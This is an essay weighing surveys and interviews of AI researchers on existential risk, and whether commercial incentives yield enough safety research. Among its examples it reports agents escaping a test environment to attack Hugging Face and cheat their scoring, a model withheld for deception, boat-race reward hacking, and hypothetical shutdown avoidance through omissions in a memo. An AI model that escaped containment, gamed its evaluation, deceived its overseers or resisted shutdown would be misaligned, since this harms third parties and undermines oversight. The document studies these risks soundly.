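The large surveys all came before the incidents of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes the investigation by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to cheat it. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 had seen nothing comparable, and the results were published more than 18 months later.

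The only poll from after the incidents is a small one by the news site Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 103 researchers answered online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, though not necessarily peer-reviewed ones. Even in a random sample of this size, chance alone could shift a result by almost ten points in either direction.

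Nearly 40% of respondents wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 34% preferred slower progress, but the questions differed and the gap is well within the margin of error. When Cybernews asked about AI that improves itself, 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% said it was not plausible at all. Yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers were how people would use it and its effects on society.

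## What doubters say when asked for their reasons

Survey answers rarely show why researchers doubt existential risk or who they expect to do the safety research. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, asked 97 AI researchers about these subjects in video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. Many were early in their careers, including 38 doctoral students, and about two-thirds worked only at universities. These interviewees are more representative of ordinary AI researchers than the five people AI Impacts chose for their optimism.

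### The two arguments

Gates's invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, because mentioning them might have attracted people who already had strong opinions. The conversations began with what the researchers found exciting or worrying about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years. Gates then asked whether anyone would ever build very general AI, such as a system that could do the job of a chief executive or a scientist, and presented two arguments that it would be dangerous.

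The first was the alignment argument. Suppose a company tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Developers find it hard to turn such wishes into something a machine can optimise, so a highly intelligent system may not do exactly what its designers intended. In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) gave a real example of reward hacking from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted an AI to win the race but rewarded it for points, so it circled in one corner collecting bonuses and never finished.

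The second argument was that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal afterwards. If the AI chief executive needs people to approve a one-page memo, it might leave out the facts that would make them shut it down. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

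About 60% of the researchers who responded to each argument said at some point that it was valid (55 of 95 for the alignment argument and 55 of 91 for the argument about instrumental incentives). In these counts, Gates's team included people who also rejected the argument. Since 58 of the 95 called the alignment argument invalid at some point, at most 37 accepted it without ever rejecting it.

Opinions about AGI were also unsettled. Nine of the 30 people who said AGI would never happen also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Many had hardly thought about the subject before, and Gates found that few had considered what AI might be like in 50 years.

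### Who they expected to solve the problem

A common reason for rejecting the alignment argument was that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work. People who give this reason expect AI to be safe by default. Bergal heard a similar view from the optimists, who thought problems would be fixed as they came up.

However, this category combined answers with opposite implications for whether anyone needs to fund safety research. A researcher who says that the field will solve alignment may be counting on the dedicated safety teams that already exist at Google and OpenAI. She may instead mean that engineers will keep improving a system that misunderstands its users because it is a bad product.

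Gates called the expectation that alignment would follow from ordinary progress a "point of confusion." He did not think it necessarily would, given who was developing the systems and what their goals were.

Other interviewees said, more specifically, that developers would test systems before releasing them, notice anything wrong and add safeguards. Some expected people to supervise advanced AI, or one AI to monitor another. Others thought people could physically stop a misbehaving system, and a few suggested not telling it that it could be stopped. Gates answered that an AI able to reason as well as a person might anticipate an attempt to stop it and copy itself elsewhere, or deceive its supervisors. It could also work out, without being told, that machines can be switched off.

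People who give these reasons still think safety matters. The interviewees assumed that somebody would design the necessary tests, carry them out and decide what to do about a failure. Gates's team had the impression that many researchers thought "other people are on top of this", meaning that leading companies, governments or society in general already had rules and safety measures or would introduce them in time. The team did not count how many held this opinion, but this is the most direct evidence from the interviews about who doubters expect to do the work.

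Most of them probably did not base their judgment on knowledge of that work. Although 76% had heard of AI safety, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Someone who does not know that a field exists cannot know whether it has enough people. Such a person's confidence is more like the trust most of us have in bridges, which we cross without asking who inspected them. That trust is reasonable because inspectors have been checking bridges for generations. Gates told the Stanford audience that far fewer people were working on the safety of advanced AI than on making AI more capable, and that the safety community was growing more slowly.

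Some other objections imply that there is less to solve. Interviewees pointed out that people have alignment problems too. An employee who cares more about his bonus than about the company can still be useful, because managers check his work and he has limited power. Gates replied that most people are much less powerful than advanced AI might be, and much more like one another. Other interviewees said that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that nobody would give an AI the kind of objective that makes it resist being switched off.

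Seventeen interviewees volunteered that misuse was a bigger problem than badly aligned AI, and 11 that other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, which may have made people think more about nuclear war. Another seven said they would need to know what kind of AGI people were building before they could make it safe, much as Hanson had argued. Gates had some sympathy with this view, and would also have favoured waiting if AGI were 300 years away.

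Gates also asked some of the researchers how they wanted their colleagues' attitudes to change. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 thought AI was overhyped. The 18 may not be typical, since Gates tended to ask only when there was time left or the person seemed passionate.

### Whether they would do the research themselves

Near the end of the later interviews, Gates usually asked whether the researcher would work on alignment. Of the 55 people who responded, 13 were interested and three were already working on it. Another 35 either declined or said they worked on the safety of current systems.

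Those who declined mostly gave reasons related to their own careers. They had other interests and skills, or did not think the problem was theirs to address. Some doubted they could contribute because they did not feel they were at the forefront of AI. Others first wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. Gates admitted at the time that no current system had shown the incentives in the second argument. A researcher who wanted such examples in 2022 might reconsider after reading about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

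Almost all the researchers who were interested in safety research wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive to work on it. A theorist who proves results about optimisation, for example, cannot do much with the general idea that superintelligence might be dangerous, but she might work on a well-defined problem about what happens when a system optimises the wrong objective. One person had tried research on long-term safety and found it depressing to do without a community of colleagues.

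Among the 50 people who gave clear answers to both questions, those who had not accepted the alignment argument were about as interested in alignment work as those who had. Of the 13 who had not accepted it, four (31%) were interested. Of the 37 who had, nine were interested and three were already doing the work, for a total of 32%. The comparison probably overstates doubters' interest, because Gates tended not to ask about alignment work when someone had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. The 13 were therefore probably the most receptive of the 40 who had not accepted the argument. None of the people who ruled out AGI expressed interest in alignment work.

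A more surprising group of 25 people accepted that misaligned AI would be dangerous but did not want to work on it. Like most scientists, they had specialities, supervisors and papers to finish. A problem that many researchers agree is serious may still attract very few of them if each expects someone better placed to take it up.

### An interviewer with a case to make

Gates hoped to persuade the interviewees. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a May 2022 post that released the first 11 conversations, Gates describes having "laid out some reasons to be concerned" and explains how to change an AI researcher's mind. The post compares the interviews with therapy, which also tries to change people's beliefs and behaviour, and recommends being friendly and knowing the arguments well. Gates also told the Stanford audience that there was a very good possibility of dying early because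 of AGI.

This probably led to more agreement than a neutral interviewer would have found. It is awkward to keep telling a friendly, well-informed person that their main worry is mistaken, especially when you are hearing the argument for the first time. The reasons people gave for rejecting the arguments are therefore more reliable than the number who accepted them, because people gave those reasons despite the pressure to agree. Gates's objections also made the interviewees explain themselves. A questionnaire would have recorded only that someone trusted human oversight, but Gates could ask what would happen if the AI deceived the overseers.

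The analysis also has weaknesses. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, knowing whose they were, and no second person systematically checked the results.

At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work.

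Gates asked whether the conversation had a lasting effect but not in which direction, so the half of the researchers who said yes had not necessarily become more worried. A doubter who later found a better objection could truthfully answer yes. The people who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report an effect, with 21 of 47 doing so, compared with 21 of the other 35. Some of the 21 in the second group may have accepted the argument later, and others may just have found the conversation interesting.

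Interest in alignment work did not predict action. Of the 13 people who had expressed an interest, 11 answered the question about new actions, and none reported any. The 12 people who did report a new action had all either turned down alignment work during the interview or given no answer about it. The numbers are small, but they are some reason for caution about surveys in which researchers only say that they support safety research.

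### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field's survey was based on Gates's 42 interviews. The language model Claude extracted the main objections from the transcripts, and respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) responded. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

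Field found that people with the "controllable tool" outlook also tended to believe that they can always turn off a system that behaves badly and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook, who expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Many respondents combined parts of both outlooks, and most of the correlations between the opinions were well short of perfect.

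The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement and the average rating in three professions.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
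| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The first two statements look contradictory, but many people must have agreed with both. The smallest possible overlap is:

43% + 77% − 100% = 20%

So nearly half of those who called the risks overstated, and possibly more, also thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. A researcher might hold both opinions if she thinks the public discussion greatly exaggerates a real danger. If newspapers put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and she puts it at 3%, she can say that they overstate it and still want her colleagues to take it seriously.

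The third statement, that safety work often wastes time, is a better test of what doubters think of the research. Since 83% of respondents did not agree with it, at least 26% of the sample called the risks overstated but did not agree that safety work often wastes time. That is at least six in ten of those who called the risks overstated. Some of them may have been neutral about safety work, and not calling it a waste of time is only weak support.

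On average, industry respondents agreed more than any other group that the risks are overstated, and less than any other group, even the safety researchers, that safety work wastes time. Perhaps engineers who have to keep products running see the benefit of ordinary safety work, such as finding out why a model fails for some customers. But Field's percentages and averages imply only 14 industry respondents and seven or eight safety researchers, so two or three different respondents could have reversed the order.

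Field also asked respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that the pressing danger was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Someone with this view would presumably not trust those corporations to do enough safety research unprompted. Another did not believe that neural networks could ever produce AGI, but thought that people could certainly use AI where it did not belong, for example by letting a neural network directly control a vehicle. That is close to Dietterich's position. A third worried about gradual damage to society from fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons, and thought it a mistake to attribute catastrophic risk to rogue AI. A fourth said that today's language models had no motives or objectives of their own.

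None of the four thought AI was harmless. Three named harms that people would have to prevent, and the fourth made a point about how language models work. These answers were selected from a small survey, so they illustrate opinions but don't show how common they are.

### Whether doubt comes from unfamiliarity

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. If so, many doubters would change their minds after hearing the arguments.

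The respondents knew little about some of the central ideas. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, while 16% knew a little and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but at least 37% had. The alignment problem was much better known, and 47% knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, so the relationship is not strong, although Field describes it as strong in the conclusion. With around 100 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be as strong as −0.4 or very close to zero.

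The safety researchers may account for much of this correlation. They know the vocabulary from their work, and they firmly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. If the seven who rated the statements averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.2, the gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. These averages are guesses, but they show how much a few people can affect such a result. Repeating the calculation without the safety researchers would show how much of the correlation is due to them.

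Even a strong correlation would not show whether knowing safety concepts makes researchers worry or worrying makes them learn the concepts. A researcher who fears that AI will escape human control has more reason to read about instrumental convergence than one who expects AI to remain a tool. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but learning the term would not make an astronomer believe in it. Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning concepts. A doubter could use that correlation in the same way, to argue that the worry comes from ignorance of how AI works.

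A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether their views change. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were a passage by Russell on alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents liked Russell's passage best. When they rated the statements again afterwards, they were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts had about the same effect as the Wired article.

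This counts somewhat against the idea that doubters merely need to hear the arguments. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading also can't make anyone familiar with a field of research. Two respondents understood an argument well enough to say what they disliked about it. One objected that the reading naively extrapolated from a graph, and the other that it offered drama in place of evidence.

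Gates's interviews gave people much longer to consider the arguments. Of the roughly 57 interviewees who had not heard of AI alignment, 30 (53%) accepted the alignment argument when Gates explained it, compared with about 64% of the 39 or so who had. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the doubt, but more than a third of those who had heard of alignment were not convinced, and having heard of it requires much less than knowing the research.

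In a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, one reader argued that many AI researchers know the arguments well and have at least started Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gates agreed about the five people recommended for the interviews, who had thought an unusual amount about alignment, but said most of the larger sample had not. Some doubters probably know the arguments and others don't. A vision specialist who has never considered the question may change her mind after an hour's conversation. Davis, who reviewed Bostrom's book, and Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky for years, already understood the idea.

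### Academics and company researchers in 2025

ChatGPT appeared after Gates's interviews, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about a more specific danger. They asked about AI that can do AI research, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI builds a better one faster than the last until the process no longer needs people.

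Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had published on the subject, and found ten of the interviewees through personal contacts. They deliberately included people with contrary opinions. Their sample is therefore much better informed than Gates's, but it is weak evidence of how common any opinion is in the field.

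Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. A larger group, mostly academics, thought it possible but were not very concerned, usually for technical reasons. Some expected a shortage of computing power or data to slow progress. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such an idea in advance. A researcher at a large technology company said they would think an intelligence explosion was closer if models got better at judging research ideas in areas they had not been trained on.

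People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Everyone interviewed at those companies said they regularly discussed the subject at work. One employee was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. An academic said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor explained that academics are expected to criticise, and may appear not to know enough if they don't.

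These differences make it harder to attribute doubt to ignorance. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong as the models improved, and outsiders do not see that evidence first-hand. But people who believe in AGI are more likely to take jobs at companies that are trying to build it. More sceptical interviewees added that these companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. An academic's doubt may likewise reflect what colleagues will tolerate. If academics avoid a subject to protect their reputations, universities will produce little research on it, even if those academics privately think it is important.

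The interviewees disagreed about "red lines", meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI crossed them. A forecaster pointed out that a precise limit, such as a test score, tends to stop matching the danger it is meant to represent. Another interviewee expected checking compliance to be a nightmare. A researcher at a leading company thought that AI might pass a limit set today without much happening, in which case the rule would only have prevented useful progress. One former company researcher compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

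Transparency had much more support. Field and colleagues report that almost all the interviewees favoured it, though only five clearly said they preferred it to fixed limits. The proposals included compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more outside knowledge of the models that companies use only internally. Field and colleagues do not say separately what the two outright sceptics wanted. But someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development can still support such reports, because they will show if nothing dramatic is happening.

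Gates's interviewees relied on testing as one of the main safeguards, but outsiders can test only the systems they can use. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it. If companies kept it to themselves, outsiders would depend on them to find and disclose its faults.

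## Whether commercial incentives produce enough safety research

People who would leave safety to ordinary development argue that unsafe AI does not sell. This argument is weakest when the harm falls on people who are not customers, such as a passer-by hit by a delivery robot, so companies have more reason to pay for safety research that protects their customers than for research that protects others.

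### Research that pays and research that may not

Companies usually profit from making their products reliable, because customers notice when a product is unreliable. They also profit from research on getting models to follow instructions, since users will soon abandon a coding agent that deletes files they told it to leave alone. Companies have a reason to prevent misuse that makes the news, too. A firm whose image generator makes fake nude images from photographs of strangers can expect lawsuits and inquiries from regulators, and its business customers do not want to be associated with the scandal.

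Companies may even fund research that no customer has asked for, because good researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. He thinks this fear is one reason public criticism of AI companies has achieved a lot with modest effort.

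Commercial incentives are weaker for preventing rare disasters that mostly hurt other people. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing such a disaster, a manager who stays for five years has a 99.5% chance of leaving before one happens. Her bonus will probably be the same whether or not she paid for research to prevent it.

A company may also hesitate to pay for results that its rivals can copy. Safety researchers often publish their methods, and engineers change jobs. If a way of detecting deception in models cost $10 million to develop and saved each of five companies $4 million, it would be worth $20 million to the industry, but no company would develop it alone. The five could share the cost, though each would prefer the other four to pay. This matters less if companies expect an accident at one of them to bring strict rules for all, because then each gains when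 its rivals are safer.

Other research delays a launch. If a test takes two months and a rival is one month behind, the company that runs the test launches second. It may lose sales to the rival, so the delay can be very expensive for the company even though it does the public little harm.

Some unsafe products sell well. A chatbot that agrees with a lonely user's delusions may keep him talking for hours, and he is unlikely to complain. Advertising makes such conversations more valuable to the company. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over advertisements in ChatGPT. She warned that they give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers, but keeping that promise may cost it money.

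### An invented example

The following numbers are all invented, but they show how a company can spend a lot on safety and still spend too little. The company is about to launch a system that could cause one large accident. If it first spends s million dollars on safety research, the chance of the accident is:

0.1 · e^(−0.05s)

Without safety research, the chance of an accident is 10%, and each additional $14 million or so spent on research halves it. The accident would do $10 billion of damage. The company would bear $1 billion of that through compensation and lost sales, and other people would bear the rest.

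A company that cares only about money will try to minimise its research bill plus its own expected loss. In millions of dollars, that comes to:

s + 1,000 · 0.1 · e^(−0.05s)

The first million reduces the company's expected loss by nearly $5 million, and each later million reduces it by less. Beyond about $32 million (20 · ln 5), each extra dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar, so the company stops there, leaving a 2% risk.

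Spending another $1 million would still prevent nearly $10 million of expected damage, but nine-tenths of the benefit would go to other people. If all the harm is counted, the best amount to spend is about $78 million (20 · ln 50), which leaves a risk of 0.2%. The extra $46 million would prevent $180 million of expected damage, but only $18 million of that would have fallen on the company, so the company would be $28 million worse off.

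This company has removed four-fifths of the danger and can truthfully tell journalists that it spends tens of millions on safety, so it is not careless.

### Liability and regulation

Courts and governments can change the share of the harm that the company bears. If a law made it pay half the damage, it would spend about $64 million and leave a risk of 0.4%. A $4 billion fine would have the same effect, because together with the original $1 billion it would bring the company's loss to half the damage.

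| Share of the damage the company bears | Spending on research | Risk left | Spending plus all expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 | 10% | $1,000 million |
| 10% | $32 million | 2% | $232 million |
| 25% | $51 million | 0.8% | $131 million |
| 50% | $64 million | 0.4% | $104 million |
| 100% | $78 million | 0.2% | $98 million |

Raising the share the company pays from a tenth to a half saves $128 million overall, while raising it from a half to the whole saves only another $6 million. An imperfect liability law could therefore do a lot of good.

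Even if the law made a company liable for all the damage, no court could make it pay more than it is worth, so a company worth $2 billion would spend only about $46 million on safety and leave a 1% risk. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if insurers could tell which companies were dangerous and charge them more. A regulator could instead forbid the launch until the risk fell to 0.2%. The company's share of the damage would then no longer matter, but someone would have to measure the risk.

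This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want when they ask regulators to step in where harm falls on others. Companies have a financial interest in how strict that regulation is. Anthropic says it favours regulation, but Wiblin reports that it circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for the government to stop a company's training. The Commerce Secretary would have had to convince a single federal court that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. Each order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have barred states from requiring companies to report incidents or undergo independent evaluation.

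### What the example leaves out

Real companies, unlike the one in the example, don't know exactly how much safety a million dollars buys. They have to guess both the size of the danger and the value of the research, so their managers' opinions matter a great deal.

Suppose the managers think the risk without research is 1%, when it is really 10%. They expect the first million spent on research to save the company less than half a million, so they spend nothing and the 10% risk remains. A company that understands its incentives can therefore neglect safety because its leaders doubt that its systems are dangerous, even if the law would make it pay for much of the damage.

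The example also leaves out the cost of delay. If every million dollars of research delayed the launch enough to lose another million in sales, the company would spend only $18 million and leave a 4% risk. But managers who care about strangers, or who want to attract researchers with strong views on safety, might spend more than the calculated amount.

Extinction fits the calculation worst of all, because nobody would be left to sue the company or fine it.

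### What companies research

In "Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, and sorted them into nine approaches. They also considered how strong an incentive companies had to pursue each approach, because companies may have good reasons to keep some research secret.

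"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies", a 2024 review, found few or no papers on three approaches and did not expect companies to gain much more reason to pursue them. The three are safety by design, which means building systems that people can show to be safe from the way they work; multi-agent safety, which studies what happens when many AI systems interact; and research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, much as biologists breed mice with a disease to study it.

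Their expectation about model organisms now looks too pessimistic. In March 2025, Anthropic described a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden goal so that teams of researchers could practise finding it. No customer wants to buy such a model, but Anthropic paid for the work without waiting for an accident, perhaps to learn something useful for its products, to attract researchers or simply to make AI safer.

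Multi-agent safety mattered sooner than most people expected. In the July 2026 attack, agents that were supposed to work separately sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania. Companies now have a commercial reason to study how agents communicate. More research in 2024 would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since a better test environment might have been enough to prevent it.

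The history of OpenAI's "Superalignment" team is less encouraging. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power that the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, in 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Lawfare, a website on law and security, quotes Leike as saying that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Safety experiments compete with products for computing power, and a company with customers waiting for its products can easily postpone research on AI that does not yet exist.

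In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an independent assessment in which a panel of outside experts graded eight AI companies on their conduct and plans rather than their papers. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company received better than a D for its plans to control AI at least as capable as people. The institute, which fears extreme risks, chose the criteria. A doubter who doesn't expect people to lose control of such AI has little reason to mind a low grade for failing to plan for it. But several of the companies say they are trying to build such AI, so the grade does show a gap between their ambitions and their preparations.

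### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 are evidence of how companies behave when their own systems cause trouble. That summer, AI agents escaped test environments and broke into outside organisations' computers. Companies responded with measures that took time and money. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, and at the end of the month Anthropic said it had stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Companies also moved staff to safety work.

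In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that, according to the company's head of safety systems, the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

One can read all this as evidence that commercial incentives work. An AI company whose agents attack another business embarrasses itself in front of the customers it hopes to win. John Strand, who owns a security firm, made this point when he called AI models going rogue "an actual business risk" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The cancelled release is the best evidence for this reading, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and kept the model back while competing hard for customers.

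The other reading is that the companies acted because something had already gone wrong. The pauses came after the break-ins, and the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra came when OpenAI was under unusually close scrutiny. Managers who had thought such an attack unlikely spent more once they saw the real risk, like the managers in the invented example who underestimate it. If commercial incentives work only after a visible failure, they do little about a danger whose first failure is a catastrophe.

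Earlier in the year, competition had weakened one of Anthropic's safety commitments. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some training in August, so the change did not rule out caution. But pausing some exercises for several weeks sets a company back much less than halting development while a rival carries on.

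Belief in the danger may even encourage a company to race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic was trying to reach superintelligence first because it thought itself the only responsible company. This complicates Shah's argument that a race makes no sense because extinction would be as bad for the winner as for everyone else. A developer that thinks its rivals will carry on regardless may see winning as the safest outcome available.

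Precautions also differ from research. After the criticism that autumn, OpenAI said it was tightening security in its test environments, monitoring its models more closely and working more with outside evaluators. It could do much of that with existing methods. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and called for more than these measures. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wants companies to borrow safety expertise from other fields and to see "new science" that ensures more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He thinks stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

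#### Outside evaluators

Companies have also begun to let outsiders examine their risks. In October Anthropic gave METR, one of the organisations that had investigated the July attack, the same access as an employee for this purpose. Jacob Krell, who works for the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that he welcomed the step but that six people could not audit a leading AI company, and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His job gives him some commercial interest in more inspection, but his comparison is fair.

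OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice.

The conditions give Apollo some independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell its readers so. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI granted this access without being forced to, but says it falls short of what Altman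 promised.

These evaluations could strengthen commercial incentives, because customers can't reward the safer company without knowing which one it is. But the companies can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and an evaluator who wants to return may hesitate to upset them.

### What experts expect of companies

Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. They published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

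One risk the experts assessed was "competitive dynamics", a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual, and about 7% with practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so someone can accept these estimates and still regard extinction as science fiction.

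The experts also rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable to the risks. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators. They usually rated developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable. This resembles the invented example, in which the company controls the risk but other people suffer most of the damage.

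Saeri and colleagues conclude that a developer who slows down to invest in safety pays the whole cost, while society receives most of the benefit. They compare AI with aviation and medicines, where the public is also the most exposed but mandatory standards and liability put pressure on manufacturers. They consider equivalent rules for AI to be new or missing. This argument is their own, though some of the experts in their study gave similar reasons. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts who should address the risks, but did not ask them to predict how much safety research companies would do.

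The study probably under-represented people who doubt existential risk. Participants needed experience or publications in AI governance and risk, and some nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that these volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Many participants specialised in subjects such as discrimination or false information, so some may well have doubted existential risk, but the study did not identify them.

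The Pew Research Center's "How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence" (2025) is more useful for finding out what optimists think. Pew surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States in 2024, drawing them from the authors and presenters at AI conferences. Of these, 55% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. Yet 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The smallest possible overlap is:

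55% + 56% − 100% = 11%

At least one expert in nine, and probably more, was therefore hopeful about AI but did not trust the companies. Experts can be optimistic about AI's overall effect without doubting existential risk, but a sample of conference authors this large almost certainly includes many who do doubt it. Zhang and colleagues' respondents had moderate trust in most Western technology companies in 2019, but the questions differ too much to conclude that trust has fallen.

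#### Accounts from company staff

People who have worked at AI companies know more than outsiders about how those companies treat safety research, but the ones who speak publicly are rarely typical. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that employees described companies celebrating the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. If so, ambitious young engineers will learn that building models is a better route to promotion than urging caution, whatever the company's official policy on safety.

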